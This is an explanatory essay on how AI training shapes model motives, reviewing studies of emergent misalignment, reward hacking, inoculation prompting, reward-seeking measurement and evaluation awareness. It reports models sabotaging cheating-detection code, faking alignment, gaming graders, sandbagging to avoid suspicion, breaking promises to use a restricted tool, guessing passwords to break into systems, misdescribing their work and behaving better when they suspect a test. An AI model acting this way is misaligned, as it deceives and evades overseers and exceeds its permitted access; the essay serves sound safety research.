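Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model a chosen set of questions about other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

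In a second version of the experiment, the users said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same as before, but training on these examples produced almost no hostile answers.

A proxy doesn't obviously explain this result. The game-playing agent earned its reward by going to the end of the level, but hostility to humans doesn't help a model write insecure code. The training seems to have changed the model's general character, but only when the code betrayed the user.

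Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something similar in training much closer to what AI companies do. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program stop early and report success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

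As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning in half of its responses involved pretending to be better aligned than it was. After further training on ordinary conversations, using human ratings, it behaved well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted by itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses this model as an example of a context-dependent motive, because the model cares about cheating when it writes code but seems well aligned when it chats.

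MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, for instance because it would help them find faults in the tasks. The model still cheated on nearly all the tasks, and training still rewarded it for doing so, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The reward and the rewarded actions were the same with and without permission, so a theory based only on which actions earned reward cannot explain the difference.

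### Whether models seek the grader's approval

A model that cheats on tests may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned to care about its grader, the program or AI that scores its work, and it is hard to tell which. A model that seeks the grader's approval is also hard to tell from one that wants what its developers intended, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

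The researchers wanted to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changed too. Telling the model what to believe doesn't work well, because capable models notice the trick. One recent OpenAI model recognised such a setup as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. So the researchers instilled the belief by training the model on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that describe a world where the belief is true.

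Suppose the belief is about quotation marks. In the programming language Python, single and double marks do the same job, so the choice between them is purely one of style. The researchers take two copies of a model. One copy learns from the documents that the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. Each side's preference gets about 4,600 documents. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculate

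gap = R(grader: double, users: single) − R(grader: single, users: double)

where R is the share of programs that use mostly double marks. If the first copy does so in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points, and the model is siding with the grader. A negative gap means that it is siding with users.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what someone else wants, because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders. It learned from documents that European Union law required a certain style, inferred that the leaders would want to respect the law, and adopted the style. A model that had learned only what the grader liked might similarly infer that users liked the same thing.

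To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy aimed to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. In one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed much less in the other, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

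They then tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

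A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

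| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing about doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. The choice was often explicit in the late model's reasoning. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents, so it was already breaking most of its promises. The early figures are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whichever behaviour the documents said the grader rewards.

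This is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than cheating is, because a model that had only learned some tricks would have no reason to change its behaviour after learning what the grader rewards. It doesn't settle the argument that Turner began, because the method doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its present goals. The researchers also didn't test whether the model would change the reward number directly. The results come from a model without the safety training that companies normally add before release, and mostly from programming, where reinforcement learning has been used most.

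Other models' behaviour also appears to depend on how their work will be judged. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude model that had gained access to the correct answers without permission. It deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5 during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so that activity had been helping it to score well.

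### How trained conduct carries over to new tasks

AI companies publish a report called a system card with each major model, and some of these reports now describe faults in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives an example. In part of the training, the model used a computer through its screen, as a person would. A small share of these tasks began at a login page, but the model had not been given a password. Copies that guessed common passwords could log in and earn the reward.

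Anthropic then tested the model on similar tasks that didn't have this fault in training. The model tried to guess a password every time it reached a login page, and in about 20% of attempts it tried more serious ways of breaking in. Every other released Claude model that Anthropic tested also guessed every time, so the faulty tasks in this training run may not be the whole cause. Anthropic also found that training had rewarded other tricks, such as looking for files that contained the answers. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, the model used tricks like these about 15% of the time.

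About half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded cheating or made it easy, and Anthropic removed them from future training. Its staff had checked the tasks beforehand using older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of the tricks. This supports those who doubt that present models can show what stronger ones will do. Anthropic has since acknowledged that reducing such cheating gets harder as models advance.

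Results were better on some programming tasks. In one large family of them, the new model earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But on the tasks that the new model shared with the most recent earlier ones, all of them tried to find answers or hidden tests in at least a fifth of attempts. Cheating therefore rarely succeeded partly because the tasks were hard to cheat on, and not only because the models held back.

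Anthropic also counted how often the model mentioned a grader that wasn't in its instructions. It did so in most long programming tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed fairly constant. This differs from the rising trend in o3, but the two were measured differently. Mentioning a grader also doesn't show that a model is trying to please it, since a model can do either without the other. In tasks meant to teach good behaviour, the model mentioned a grader about 5% of the time by the end of training. Those cases are more worrying, because a model that behaves well to please a grader may stop when it thinks there isn't one.

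An experiment on the next model, Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, suggests that this is a real possibility. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in a situation that tempted them to cheat, then told them in one extra line of instructions that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single situation, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost perfectly honest, but closer inspection showed that it had sometimes cheated and then described its solution falsely.

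Anthropic's investigators found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of the test conversations they examined. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, we can't tell how much better the model behaved under test than it ordinarily does.

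Trained preferences can also carry over in ways that developers would welcome. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from an imaginary user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% as the next word and "tails" 1%. The preference held across 50 versions of the message, whichever side of the coin stood for the pleasant task. Before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, the model had given each side a probability of about 50%. Training on the assistant's replies had also affected what the model wrote on a user's behalf.

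### Two accounts of how training shapes motives

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris put forward the behavioural selection model, which explains AI models' motives much as evolutionary biologists explain drives. It predicts that AI models will tend towards motives that earn high reward, such as wanting reward itself, and that more training will strengthen this tendency.

Training may favour general motives over collections of habits because it can strengthen a general motive on more kinds of task. Suppose that training covers 1,000 kinds of task equally often. A habit that helps with only one of them gains strength in 0.1% of the training, while a tendency to work out what the grader wants and do it can gain strength throughout. That tendency also helps with new kinds of task for which the model has no habit. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, however, a few narrow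 motives may be enough.

After training, companies select again by testing the finished model and deciding whether to release it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward will accept and reveal its motive, while one that wants to be released, for whatever reason, will refuse. Such tests therefore remove simple reward-seekers, but some models that pass may be hiding their goals.

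Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, argue that a language model has to represent people's beliefs and desires to predict how a story or an argument continues. On their account, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict such text, leaves it able to imitate a great many characters. Later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each example in this later training is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

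A small calculation shows how this could explain the insecure code. Suppose a model starts out treating the assistant as 99% likely to be honest and 1% likely to be malicious. An honest programmer hides a serious flaw in a user's code one time in a thousand, by carelessness, and a malicious one does so half the time. After a single example of such code, the probabilities become

malicious : honest = 0.01 × 0.5 : 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 5 : 1

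so the model now treats the assistant as about 83% likely to be malicious, and a malicious character might well talk of enslaving humans. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have written it. The example then reveals nothing about character, and the chance of malice stays at 1%. Real training is messier than this. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that the later stages of training do nothing except update such probabilities.

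They compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. The behavioural selection model explains the benefit of permission differently. If the instructions allow cheating, a model motivated to follow instructions can earn the full reward by cheating, so training no longer works against that motivation. But hostility earned no reward, so this doesn't explain why cheating without permission should make a model hostile in unrelated conversations, which the persona account does predict.

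Other results also favour the persona account:

- OpenAI researchers looked inside versions of GPT-4o that had become hostile after narrow training and found a pattern of activity that largely controlled the hostility. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.
- In another experiment, a model that had learned to use old-fashioned names for birds also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.
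- Models that read more descriptions of AI behaving well in the first stage of training behaved better as finished assistants, and models that read more about AI behaving badly behaved worse.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology".

The growth of reward-seeking in o3 fits the behavioural selection model better than the persona account. The persona account could describe a character who cares about graders, perhaps an ambitious student, but it does not by itself imply that o3 would increasingly resemble that character as training continued. The spread of password-guessing is compatible with both accounts, since training rewarded it and we would also expect it from a character who treats obstacles as puzzles.

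The two accounts are compatible. Selection can start from the characters a model has learned from human writing. The more reinforcement learning companies do, the less that starting point matters.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, a model might be like an alien actor that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could drop the role. At the other, it might be like a computer simulating a person, with no aims beyond that person's. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual markings of a conversation, it treated the request as a line in a data file and filled in the rest of the file. That counts against a hidden actor with its own goals, because such an actor would presumably keep those goals outside conversations. The coin-toss experiment is harder to interpret, because the assistant's preferences affected text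 that the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

Networks can learn to pursue goals without human characters to draw on, as programs that taught themselves chess and Go from scratch have done. Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary raises the worry that longer and heavier reinforcement learning will make AI systems less like the characters in their training text. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this during 2025, though companies greatly increased such training that year. The results from o3 are some reason to expect this change.

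### Which findings have a human parallel

The coin, the keys and the hospital X-rays most closely resemble the human case, because in each a system kept following a proxy after conditions had changed. Password-guessing is similar, but the fault was already there in training, because Anthropic was rewarding something it didn't want. Our ancestors' taste for sugar, by contrast, did lead them to good food.

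Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI's wish to score well with hunger. Selection made people care a great deal about getting enough to eat, but that wish is now fairly easy to satisfy, and a well-fed person has little reason to steal bread. Developers could likewise give an AI the high score it wants, so that it has less to gain by getting round their controls. The comparison works only while the wish stays modest, and Redwood Research warns that such motives could become more ambitious once the AI is in use, for instance as copies of it influence one another through shared records. Culture has changed human desires in a comparable way, without any change in the genes that selection shaped.

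In the promise-breaking experiment, the late version of o3 changed its conduct dramatically when it learned what its grader rewarded. People don't respond this way to learning about genes. They don't, for example, start paying sperm banks to take their donations. The model was therefore much closer to pursuing its training criterion than humans are to pursuing fitness. This would be good news if the criterion matched the intended goal, but in the experiment the two differed, and the model did what the grader rewarded rather than what the company's leaders wanted.

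Inoculation prompting has no counterpart in natural selection. An allele that leads its carriers to take food from their neighbours, and so to leave more offspring, spreads equally well whether or not the neighbours gave permission. People learn during their lives to judge an act by its context, as the child in the school play does. So this result fits Pope's comparison with human learning better than it fits the argument from evolution.

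Evolution also didn't start with anything like a library of characters. Marks and colleagues point out that evolution tends to adapt existing structures, as when it turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers, and they expect training to reuse a model's characters in the same way. But no animal started, as a language model does, with detailed models of the creatures selecting it, built from those creatures' own writing.

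Awareness of being tested has no evolutionary parallel either. An animal can hide from a predator, but it can't behave one way while under natural selection and another way afterwards, because selection acts on everything that affects its descendants. An AI company, by contrast, can select only on the behaviour it tests or monitors.
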